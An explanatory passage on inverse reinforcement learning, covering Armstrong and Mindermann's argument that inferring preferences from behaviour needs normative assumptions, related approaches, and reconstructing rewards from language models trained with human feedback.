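How much the result matters in practice depends on how strong an assumption is needed to get around it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they can't be deduced from observations. Ruling out the commuter who loves delays takes only the weak assumption that people tend to pursue what they want, which the Boltzmann model includes whenever β is positive. It is much harder to decide whether someone who keeps smoking enjoys it or wants to stop and can't. Both explanations are reasonable, and they call for opposite kinds of help.

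Researchers have tried several assumptions about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that specifies particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infers them together with people's preferences. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, learning the reward and the planning together worked only when starting from a nearly optimal planner, which fits the theory well. Another approach treats apparent irrationality as the best use of limited thinking time in the environment where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice and object that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

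They find it more promising that people regularly judge one another to be irrational, and often agree about it. Since behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, people must share some normative assumptions, which an IRL method could use. People's statements are useful for the same reason. A smoker who has paid for three courses of treatment to quit, and says they wish the treatment had worked, has given evidence that a record of their smoking would not contain. Interpreting this evidence still requires assuming that people's statements about what they want are usually sincere and roughly right. Standard IRL relies on different assumptions, so each source of evidence can be used to check the other.

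The problem is easier for language models because researchers know much more about how training turned the reward into behaviour. In Beigi and colleagues' work on models trained with human feedback, the earlier version of the model serves as the reference policy, so researchers don't have to guess what the model would have done without the reward. Beigi and colleagues could also check their reconstruction against the original reward. If a developer kept the original reward secret, outsiders could only compare behaviour.
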